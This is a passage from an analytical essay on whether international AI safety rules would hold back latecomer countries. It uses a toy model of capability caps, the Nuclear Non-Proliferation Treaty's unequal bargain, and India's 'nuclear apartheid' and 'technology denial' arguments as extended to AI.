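Irwin also disputes that anyone has removed the ladder. Article XVIII of the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, lets governments use trade measures to promote selected industries, and he says many poor countries now choose not to because their earlier attempts failed. Anyone who makes the objection about AI likewise has to show which means of advance a rule takes away.

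### The rungs of the AI ladder

A latecomer in AI catches up using chips, capital, electricity, skilled people, published methods, open-weight models and the chance to learn from stronger models. A safety regime would affect some of these much more than others.

Advanced chips are the easiest to restrict because very few companies make them. Cai and Guan's Fudan University report calls computing power and chips "gatekeepers". Export controls restrict sales of the chips, whereas compute thresholds restrict only what developers do with them.

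Many latecomers are short of money and electricity, neither of which any frontier proposal rations. LaForge reports that American AI companies attracted $335 billion in private capital from 2013 to 2023, thirty times as much as Indian ones. A writer at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists what India still lacks in The Indian Express article *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, including domestic advanced chips, reliable energy, data centres, patient risk capital, and good routes from universities into industry. India does have a shared public pool of more than 34,000 AI chips. Safety rules might worsen the capital shortage, because investors avoid projects that a regulator may later stop.

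Governments cannot easily stop people abroad from studying machine learning, though visa rules and limits on sharing technology with foreigners can keep them out of the best laboratories. Practical experience is scarcer than theoretical knowledge, because engineers learn how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together mostly by doing it. A country whose firms are never allowed to attempt a large training run will therefore have few people who know how. This infant-industry argument applies to a training cap as much as to a chip control.

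Published methods and open weights both give latecomers a shortcut. Swiss chemical and drug companies benefited similarly from German ideas before Switzerland introduced a patent law in 1907. A safety regime might well block both, since a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and security measures that keep methods from thieves also keep them from honest readers. But companies already keep methods and weights secret for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with safety rules.

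Latecomers can also learn directly from a stronger model through distillation, in which a developer collects the model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. The stronger model's owner can forbid this in its terms of use and close the accounts of those who try. A government that limits foreign access to the strongest models makes distillation even harder.

Testing, incident reports and outside evaluation leave all these means in place, although they can make them more expensive.

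### A toy model

Invented numbers make it easier to compare the rules. Put the leader at 100 on a scale of AI capability and the follower at 60. The leader gains 10 points a year and the follower gains 12, perhaps because imitation is easier than invention. With no rule, the gap after *t* years is

gap = (100 + 10*t*) − (60 + 12*t*) = 40 − 2*t*

and the follower draws level after 20 years, when both stand at 300. Three rules change this in different ways.

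| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | gains 10 a year | gains 12 a year | closes in 20 years |
| Cap of 110 for everyone | stops after 1 year | reaches 110 after about 4.2 years | closes in about 4.2 years |
| Cap of 80, but the leader keeps its 100 | stays at 100 | stops at 80 after about 1.7 years | stays at 20 |
| Input control on the follower | gains 10 a year | gains only 8 a year | widens by 2 a year |

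The uniform cap lets the follower catch up sooner because the leader has to wait. It would even help a follower that gained only 8 points a year, which would fall further behind without the cap but draw level after a little over six years with it. An international ban on going beyond today's frontier would work like a cap of 100. The follower would reach the leaders after about 3.3 years, provided the ban let it climb that far.

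The cap makes the two countries equal, but it also stops the follower's progress after 4.2 years. Until then, the follower is no worse off than it would have been without a rule. After 20 years, both countries stand at 110 instead of 300. A government that fears a stronger neighbour might welcome this outcome, but one that mainly wants better medicine might not.

The cap of 80 grandfathers the leader, exempting it because it already has what the rule forbids to others. This pulls up the ladder, but the harm to the follower takes time to appear. Without any rule, the gap would take ten years to shrink to 20, and for most of that time the follower is closer to the leader under the unequal cap than it would be with no cap. After that, the cap leaves it permanently further behind. If the exemption also let the leader keep training larger models, the gap would grow by 10 points a year once the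 follower hit the cap.

Rules that apply equally to every developer can also stop followers from catching up. Suppose every developer must pay for the same tests. This reduces the leader's yearly gain by one point but the follower's by three, because the follower has a much smaller budget. Both now gain 9 points a year, and the gap stays at 40. A writer in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, rejects the idea that regulating AI at home means disarming against China, but concedes that heavy-handed rules can "entrench incumbents".

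### When a rule pulls up the ladder

In the toy model, a restriction keeps the follower behind when it slows or stops the follower below the leader's level and burdens the leader less. Grandfathering, input controls and high fixed costs all have this effect. A cap that stops the leader first does not, as long as the follower can still get what it needs to reach the cap.

The rule must also prevent progress that the follower would otherwise have made. If the follower gained only half a point a year, it would need 40 years to reach 80, and the unequal cap would not hold it back until then. Many poor countries may be in this position. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) judges that building frontier models is not a realistic goal in the near future for most developing countries. A country close to the cap could lose much more progress, even if it is a long way behind the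 leader.

Substitutes can weaken a restriction, as Japan's model factories did. A country that cannot buy the newest chips may rent computing power abroad, use more of the older chips or adapt an open-weight model. If these substitutes raised the follower's gain from 8 points a year to 11, the gap would close, but in 40 years instead of 20.

How long the rule lasts also matters. If an input control cut the follower's gain to 8 for three years and then ended, the gap would widen to 46 and equality would come in year 26 instead of year 20. That six-year delay is a serious loss, but a country can recover from it. Someone who calls a temporary control ladder-pulling therefore has to explain why the damage would outlast the rule.

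### What the model leaves out

A uniform cap might slow the leader without ever letting the follower catch up. One possible reason is that the leader can keep using the models it already has. While the follower works toward the cap, the leader can sell its models and use them to write code and run experiments. If the cap limits training compute rather than capability, better methods may also allow the leader to build stronger models with the same compute.

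In the model, each country also gains the same number of points every year, whereas a real leader can reinvest its profits. The Observer Research Foundation writer argues that AI systems help to build their successors, so the leader's advantage compounds and a follower's lag becomes harder to close. He gives no figures for this effect. But if each country gained a tenth of its own level every year, the leader would add 10 points in the first year and the follower only 6, and the gap would pass 100 within ten years without any rule. A uniform cap would then help the follower more than it does in the original model. A temporary input control would do more lasting damage, because the follower would have less to build on when the control ended.

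Finally, the model leaves out spillovers, the benefits that followers get from the leader's work without paying their full cost. A country that adapts an existing model, as the World Bank advises, relies on them. The bank reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries. These figures measure how fast people start using AI, which is much easier than building it. Suppose that 5 of the follower's 12 points come from the leader's papers, open weights and products. If a rule cut these off, the follower would gain only 7 points a year and the gap would widen by 3 a year, even if the follower could buy every chip it wanted.

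## What does the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show about unequal rules?

The toy model's unequal cap, which stops the follower at 80 and lets the leader keep 100, has a close counterpart in law. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other member to have nuclear weapons. Yet nearly all of its 191 members joined on the worse terms.

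### The bargain in the text

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state make them. It does not require them to give up their own. In Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

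Article III requires members without nuclear weapons, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Under these safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of the material goes into weapons.

The non-nuclear members get two main promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article V also offered nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs, but nobody ever supplied them.

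Article IX(3) divides the members into the two groups by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, China by little more than two years. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after that date, so no other country could qualify by testing a device.

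The NPT is the clearest case of grandfathering in law because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Driving licences also treat people unequally, but anyone who passes the test can get one, whereas no other country can now qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. A country that built a thousand warheads tomorrow would still be a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and would be in breach of it if it were a member. Changing the date would take an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII.

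The treaty also set no limit on how many weapons the five could build. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak world total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, sixteen years after the NPT took effect. In the toy model's terms, the leaders kept their 100 and then rose above it.

### The complaints of the have-nots

Argentina's diplomats called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. They meant that it prohibited nuclear weapons only for countries that didn't already have them.

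The main evidence for the complaint is the size of the remaining arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is 83 percent below the peak, but most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The total now falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, and all nine countries are modernising their forces.

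It is harder to say whether this breaks Article VI, which requires negotiation but sets no number or date. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore keep thousands of bombs and still claim good faith, while a non-nuclear member breaks Article II by making one. Members later made more specific promises, including 13 practical steps toward disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). But New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The United States says it has proposed talks among several nuclear powers, but China sees such talks as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article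 VI.

Non-nuclear members once had some leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states. Article X gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, after which a majority could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995, the members extended it indefinitely and so lost the chance to refuse renewal if the five did not disarm. In exchange they got promises, including a nuclear test ban and work toward a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty the next year, but it has not taken effect because too few of the required countries have ratified it, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

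In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans the weapons for every member, with no cut-off date, so it works like a uniform cap of zero. These equal terms did not change the behaviour of the nine nuclear-armed countries, which were free to stay out and have not joined. Nearly all the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

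The complaint about Article IV concerns access to technology. A country can enrich uranium to fuel its own power stations, but the same centrifuges can enrich it for a bomb. Exporting countries therefore restrict sales of enrichment equipment, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and many developing countries think this breaks the article's promise of the fullest possible exchange. The hardest case is Iran, where both sides' complaints can be true. The United States says Iran has enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran says that the United States and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked facilities under IAEA safeguards.

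### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference, in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, knew the final draft lacked consensus, so he never put it to the members. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the United States insisted on a line that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused the line and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

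The conference failed mainly because of a quarrel over one country's programme, so its failure is weak evidence that the five have betrayed the bargain. Their edits to the draft are much stronger evidence. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first version with the last and shows that delegates removed or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even though they were accusing one another of arms build-ups and secret tests at the same conference.

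The other members did stop the United States from deleting support for the test-ban treaty. The outcome was weaker on attacks against nuclear power stations and other civilian sites. Sethi and Samudra (2026) complain that the conference failed to mention that such attacks were becoming normal, though some general language about them survived, according to the UN's summary.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many non-nuclear states will conclude that the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states value it only as a way to stop others from getting the bomb. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other countries will continue to keep their promises if the five do not keep theirs.

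### Why almost everyone joined anyway

Most non-nuclear members have so far kept their promises, though Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but only North Korea has done so. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, four countries voted against it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA's record of the vote. Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, while Brazil, Argentina and Algeria abstained. All 25 except India have since joined.

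The best argument for the treaty is that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the treaty and the arrangements around it prevented a world with 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Apart from the original five, the states with nuclear weapons are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea.

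Limiting the number of nuclear states may benefit countries without nuclear weapons more than countries that have them. Two rival neighbours are usually safer if neither has a bomb than if both do, but each has a reason to build one if it suspects the other. Mutual promises, checked by inspectors, reduce that suspicion. A country benefits from its neighbour's restraint whatever the United States does with its warheads. If an AI system could be as dangerous as a weapon, the same might be true of limits on AI. Pakistan, which fears Indian autonomous weapons, might value a limit that bound India more than the chance to catch up with the United States.

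Countries can agree to nuclear inspections without joining the NPT. In 1991, years before either joined the treaty, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material under rules that treated both countries alike.

Under the full objection, an unequal rule is acceptable if it averts a grave danger, no more equal rule would do so, and the countries it disadvantages receive something in return. The NPT meets the first condition if it really slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is doubtful that it meets the other two. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is more equal and would avert more of the danger if the nuclear-armed countries accepted it. They cannot fairly use their own refusal to justify a rule that favours them. But a government in Dhaka or Nairobi cannot make them accept the ban, so it may be better off under an unequal treaty than under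 none, and still have a just complaint against the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

### How much did the treaty cause?

Defenders of the NPT point out that no country has made nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains one way the treaty could have caused this. The treaty gives governments better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier.

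Sceptics answer that countries join because they have already decided against the bomb. The political scientist Richard Betts once challenged the treaty's supporters to name a country that would have sought nuclear weapons without it, and said he could think of none. This challenge is a little unfair, because a leader who never starts a programme leaves few documents explaining why. But it weakens the case for crediting the treaty with the whole gap between nine nuclear states and 30.

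CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect reached varied results. Members are less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons, but it is hard to separate the effect of membership from whatever made a country willing to join. Almost every country is now a member, which also leaves very few non-members for comparison.

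American power is a rival explanation. Taiwan and South Korea had both signed the treaty but still pursued weapons programmes in the 1970s. They stopped under pressure from Washington, which they depended on for their defence. West Germany and Japan had American protection and so less need for a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in a book about American policy that sanctions helped, and reviewers broadly accepted his case in a roundtable held by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies. The effect of sanctions is hard to study because the threat works best on leaders who give up their programmes before anyone imposes sanctions.

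These causes are hard to separate, because Washington could cite the treaty when it pressured an ally, and IAEA inspectors could tell it where to look. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, Robert Einhorn, a former American official, praises the treaty together with export controls, inspections, the threat of sanctions and the norm the treaty created. The treaty probably helped, but as part of this larger system. Its near-universal membership is weaker evidence of free consent than it looks, because although some members probably judged the bargain worthwhile, others faced a penalty for refusing it.

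It is also uncertain whether disarmament by the five affects other countries' choices. Scheinman (2021) describes parties split into rigid camps over this question, with supporters of arms control generally believing in the link. The timing does not fit a simple link. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons while the superpowers were building tens of thousands of them, and India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, in the decade of the deepest cuts. If the link is weak, countries being asked to sign an AI treaty today have reason to worry, because the leading AI countries could break their side of the bargain for decades without losing the other members.

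### Atoms for Peace

The offer of peaceful nuclear technology is older than the treaty. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency. The agency would use it for medicine, for farming and to generate electricity, especially in what he called the "power-starved areas of the world".

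The IAEA opened in 1957, but it never became the bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. Most countries dealt directly with the United States, which signed agreements with dozens of them, sold or gave them research reactors and fuel, and trained their scientists. One of these reactors, the first in Africa, started up in 1959 in what is now Kinshasa, the capital of DR Congo. Congolese mines had supplied much of the uranium for the first American bombs.

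DR Congo still has no nuclear power station, and South Africa has the only one operating in Africa. Atoms for Peace gave many poorer countries trained people, medical isotopes and laboratories, but little electricity. The main obstacles were the cost of a full-size reactor and the small size of many electricity grids, and a right to peaceful technology could not remove either. A promise to share AI could similarly bring little benefit if the receiving country lacked the data centres and engineers to use it.

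The programme also spread skills and materials that were useful for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Export restrictions tightened afterwards, so countries that came late to nuclear technology faced stricter terms than earlier adopters had.

Ahmad (2026) argues in the Pakistani magazine essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* that the United States never really offered to share its nuclear expertise. He writes that it leased the expertise out and kept the right to evict the tenant, and he cites decades of American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme. He thinks American offers of AI technology to allies work the same way. Pakistan is an awkward example, because it was building a bomb and had never joined the NPT, so it could not appeal to Article IV. But his argument about dependence doesn't rest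 on Pakistan's innocence, because a supplier that controls access to a technology can withdraw it even without a good reason.

### How closely does AI resemble nuclear weapons?

Several proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the NPT as a precedent for a ban on large training runs. It was published by MIRI, a Californian research institute that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed the US-led partnership mentioned earlier and a ban on exporting advanced chips to states whose AI regulation an international agency had not certified. Critics of the nuclear model include Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who wrote the 2023 Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, and LaForge, who opposes an IAEA for AI.

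For the ladder-pulling objection, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is economic. A country loses almost no income by giving up nuclear weapons, and Japan and Germany became rich without them. Frontier AI models are commercial products, so a country that may not build them could lose an industry as well as a weapon, and the same unequal rule would cost latecomers more. Enrichment is a closer nuclear comparison because it has a useful civilian purpose, but exporters restrict it because of its military use. Developing countries have fought harder over enrichment than over any other Article IV issue. However, the leaders can sell access to a frontier model, while nobody may sell a bomb, so a restricted country could still get some of the benefits.

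AI is also much easier to copy. Each new nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, even if its makers already know how to build one. Anyone who obtains the weights of a trained model can copy them in hours for almost nothing, although running the model still takes chips. A leader can therefore give a model to Bangladesh and still have it. But a supplier can stop sending reactor fuel, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights, so leaders will prefer to rent out access that they can cut off.

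Governments own all nuclear weapons and can carry out much of the NPT by giving orders to their own officials, whereas private companies own most frontier models. The five nuclear-weapon states gained power and status from their exemption, but not customers. An AI treaty that exempted existing developers would protect their shareholders from future competitors, and the suspicion that the safety case serves somebody's profits would be harder to answer than it was in 1968.

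IAEA inspectors can verify compliance by weighing uranium, sealing containers and detecting radiation. AI chips are physical objects too, and the large clusters needed for frontier training use a lot of electricity. MIRI's draft relies on this and would require countries to put even fairly small clusters in declared buildings where inspectors can monitor them. But the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and better methods can reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so an inspector who counts every chip correctly may still misjudge what a country can do with them.

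No AI rule yet has a permanent cut-off date like the one in Article IX(3). A nuclear test was a clear event that seismographs could often detect from abroad, whereas AI capability rises gradually and developers disagree about what tests of it show. A list of permitted AI powers would therefore look even more arbitrary than the NPT's. MIRI's draft avoids such a list by applying its training limits to every party, including the United States and China. But it reserves five of the 15 seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five countries that the NPT exempts.

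Nuclear technology has a measurable difference between its civilian and military forms. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to under 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. This gap gives less protection than it appears to, because most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done by the time uranium is fit for a power station. AI may have no such dividing line. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. An AI version of Article IV would promise access to peaceful uses of a system that also has dangerous ones, and the leaders could nearly always give a safety reason for refusing.

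If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, an AI treaty would need much tighter controls than the NPT, on the leading countries as well as on latecomers. Five more countries acquired the bomb after 1970 or, in Israel's case, shortly before, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The world has so far survived this spread. But MIRI considers even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so a treaty that prevented proliferation no better than the NPT would fail.

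## Does India apply its "nuclear apartheid" critique to AI?

India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in 1968, and it has never joined. Its best-known argument against the treaty is that it creates a "nuclear apartheid", with one standard of security for some countries and a lower one for the rest. Indian officials now make similar complaints about AI, though none of their reported statements from September 2025 to December 2026 uses the phrase. As part of its case against the treaty, India also used to demand that the nuclear powers give up their weapons, but it has not asked the leading AI countries to stop building more capable models.

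### Singh's argument

In May 1998, India tested five nuclear devices underground. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and later foreign minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the American journal Foreign Affairs (Singh 1998). He starts from the principle that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. The five recognised nuclear powers evidently thought the weapons made them safer, since they insisted on keeping them. Singh asks why deterrence should work in the West but not in India.

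Singh uses "apartheid" to describe unequal nuclear protection as well as the division between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. He points out that most countries without nuclear weapons still had nuclear protection. A framework of four nuclear powers and their partners stretched "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", and the United States also covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia. According to Singh, only Africa and southern Asia were left outside. Like free trade in List's argument, the same promise therefore had unequal effects. Giving up the bomb was a much smaller sacrifice for Japan than it would have been for India, which China had attacked in 1962, two years before the first Chinese nuclear test.

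Singh thinks India could have lived with an unused ability to build nuclear weapons if the five recognized nuclear powers had not made their own weapons permanently legitimate. In his view, they did so in 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely. The 1996 test-ban treaty made things worse because it banned testing after the nuclear powers had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. They could keep what they had learned, so latecomers needed further tests far more than they did. A late addition to the text also prevented the treaty from taking effect without India and 43 other named countries, a requirement Singh calls coercive.

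He demands "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament or equal security for the entire world", meaning that the rules should apply either to every country or to none.

### Where the argument is weak

The principle of equal security for all would justify nuclear weapons for many countries besides India. Everything Singh says about deterrence applies to Pakistan, which had a larger and stronger neighbour and tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998. He accepts that Pakistan is now a nuclear-weapon state, but one of his main complaints is that China helped Pakistan become one and the United States failed to stop it. He wants exporters to obey the non-proliferation rules when they deal with Pakistan, but denies that the same rules should restrict India.

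In the article's last section, "Join the club", Singh says that nuclear status is an objective fact and "not, in actuality, a conferment", so India doesn't need anyone's permission to have it. This is a reasonable description of power, but it doesn't help countries that cannot build a bomb. India's tests added to the group of nuclear states but left the inequality in place for everyone still outside.

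India also had its own reasons to want the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India did not need nuclear weapons for security because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved over the previous decade, and added that India had itself long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

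In reply to the charge that the government tested to please voters, Singh says that a single small device would have been enough for that, whereas India tested a range of designs, including a thermonuclear one. The range does suggest that the scientists wanted military data, but it doesn't explain why a government elected in March tested in May.

None of this shows that the NPT is fair. A country can complain about an unjust rule for selfish reasons, just as an AI company can gain from a rule that is needed. But India's record makes it a less reliable witness for other excluded countries, because it objected to the inequality while also trying to join the countries that benefited from it.

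### Technology denial

Singh's phrase caught on partly because Indians could point to a long series of refusals by foreign suppliers. The most important refusals followed India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, authorised secret diplomacy to bring the main exporting countries together, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. This led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear goods. The group published its first guidelines in 1978.

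The Nuclear Suppliers Group's official history says India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* states that India diverted its imports. Singh insists that India broke no international agreement, and India had indeed never signed the NPT. But Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and the heavy water on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. The suppliers were responding to India's conduct, so the group's origin is weak evidence that they simply wanted to hold back a poor country.

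Later refusals concerned technologies with more obvious civilian uses. In the late 1980s, the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer its scientists wanted and offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting. American officials worried that India would use the faster machine to design bombs and missiles. India set up a state research centre, C-DAC, which produced the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991.

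India took much longer to build its own cryogenic rocket engines, which burn gases liquefied at very low temperatures and which it needed to launch heavy satellites. In 1991 it agreed to buy some from the Soviet Union, together with the technology to make more. The United States said the sale broke an agreement among exporters to limit the spread of missiles, and imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies in 1992. Indian engineers objected that cryogenic engines make poor missiles because they take so long to fuel. In 1993 Russia gave way and sold the engines without the technology. India first launched a satellite with its own cryogenic engine in January 2014.

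Many Indians conclude from these cases that being denied technology makes the country stronger. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, a June 2026 commentary, says that each refusal eventually pushed India towards making the technology itself. This is true of the supercomputer and the rocket engine, but we remember those cases because India succeeded. India still imports its advanced chips. And a twenty-year delay, which a space programme can survive, would be enormous in AI.

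Russia's revised offer, engines without the know-how, resembles the subscriptions to foreign models that AI latecomers can usually get today.

### The exception of 2008

India's exclusion from most nuclear trade ended on 6 September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export guidelines. The guidelines allowed exports to a country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if it put all its nuclear material under international safeguards, which India could not do without exposing its weapons programme. The United States had asked the other members for the exception because it wanted to sell India reactors and build a closer partnership.

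The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) opens by calling for the "widest possible implementation" of the NPT. It then allows members to disregard certain paragraphs of the group's guidelines when they sell to safeguarded civilian facilities in India, which had refused for forty years to join the NPT. In return, India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, work towards a treaty ending the production of bomb material, and follow the group's guidelines in its own exports.

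The exception took three days of negotiations in Vienna. According to Pacific Forum (2019), the second day's talks broke off at 2.30 in the morning over whether the text should automatically end all cooperation if India tested again. Switzerland and New Zealand then accepted a revised version, but Austria and Ireland held out, reportedly with encouragement from China. The final text contains no automatic cut-off. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, complained that the United States had used "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed the deal.

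India sought an exception for itself rather than a change to the group's rule for everyone. During the talks, Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, referred to "an exception for India" and, in the next paragraph, to India's commitment to the "non-discriminatory" elimination of nuclear weapons. The exception was itself discriminatory, since Pakistan wanted a similar one and did not get it, and countries that had given up the bomb under the NPT received nothing new.

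Calling this mere hypocrisy would be unfair, because India had never accepted the rule, it needed uranium for its power stations, and staying shut out would not have helped Pakistan or anyone else. But the waiver shows how suppliers can keep a restrictive rule in place by exempting the country best able to challenge it. If the leading AI countries one day reach a similar arrangement with India, its consent will be very weak evidence that their rules are fair to Bangladesh or Kenya.

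India then tried to join the regimes that had once been used against it. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports in 2018. It also applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China objected that India had not signed the NPT.

### From "stigmatisation" to "technology denial"

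India's first position on AI was a fairly mild version of its "nuclear apartheid" complaint. Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that governments should avoid the "stigmatisation of technologies" and must not restrict access for development (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*). He also accepted that AI carries risks and supported regulation of its military uses. He wanted arms control discussed in inclusive forums and mentioned the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission, where India has the same standing as any other member.

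George's demand resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy, and suppliers could evade it the same way, by citing a dangerous use.

The following month, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that India bore a special responsibility on AI because Global South countries looked to it for inspiration, according to ThePrint's *India ‘bears responsibility’ on AI, says Jaishankar* (2025). In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. The organisers complained that "select nations and corporations" held most of the world's AI resources, as Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* reports. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India could become an AI powerhouse as a creator and not just a consumer.

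More than 90 countries endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*. The declaration's aims include wider access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in people's skills, and the use of AI for growth and social good. India's petroleum minister, Hardeep Singh Puri (2026), says in the Malayalam-language article *എഐ മുന്നേറ്റവും ദേശീയ ശേഷിയുടെ അടിസ്ഥാന യുക്തിയും* that the declaration puts flexible safeguards ahead of strict enforcement. He describes a planned global "compute bank", modelled on the cheap computing time that India's government offers at home, and writes that the world cannot let a few powers decide how AI systems are built.

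Jaswant Singh could have made that last remark, but he wanted to constrain powerful countries, whereas the declaration's aims concern what weaker countries should get. Nidhi Singh (2026) of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, defends this change of emphasis. She says the summit established development and the spread of AI as legitimate aims of international cooperation, which need not wait until the safety questions are settled. These priorities make sense for a country whose people have benefited little from AI, but they leave open what India would do if the danger proved serious enough to require limits on everyone.

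At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, warned that the Global South could not take a meaningful part in AI governance without more capacity of its own, as Business Today's *India At UN* reports. In September, Jaishankar spoke of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem.

India made its sharpest statement at the Security Council on 24 November 2026, when its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said, "We must address technology denial", and objected to countries using "export control and licensing regimes" to gain an advantage over others. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) also quotes him saying that the Global South must not become "mere consumers" with no say in how AI is developed and regulated.

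Indian officials had used "technology denial" for decades to describe the nuclear, missile and computer restrictions, so Harish could recall that history without mentioning apartheid. Commentators have been more direct. Gupta (2017), in *India should get ahead of AI apartheid with fighter tech*, predicted an "AI apartheid" like the earlier ones in nuclear, missile and supercomputer technology. The Deccan Herald commentary describes the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models as déjà vu for India. The comparison with nuclear apartheid is not part of the government's usual language on AI, though an Indian official may have made it somewhere.

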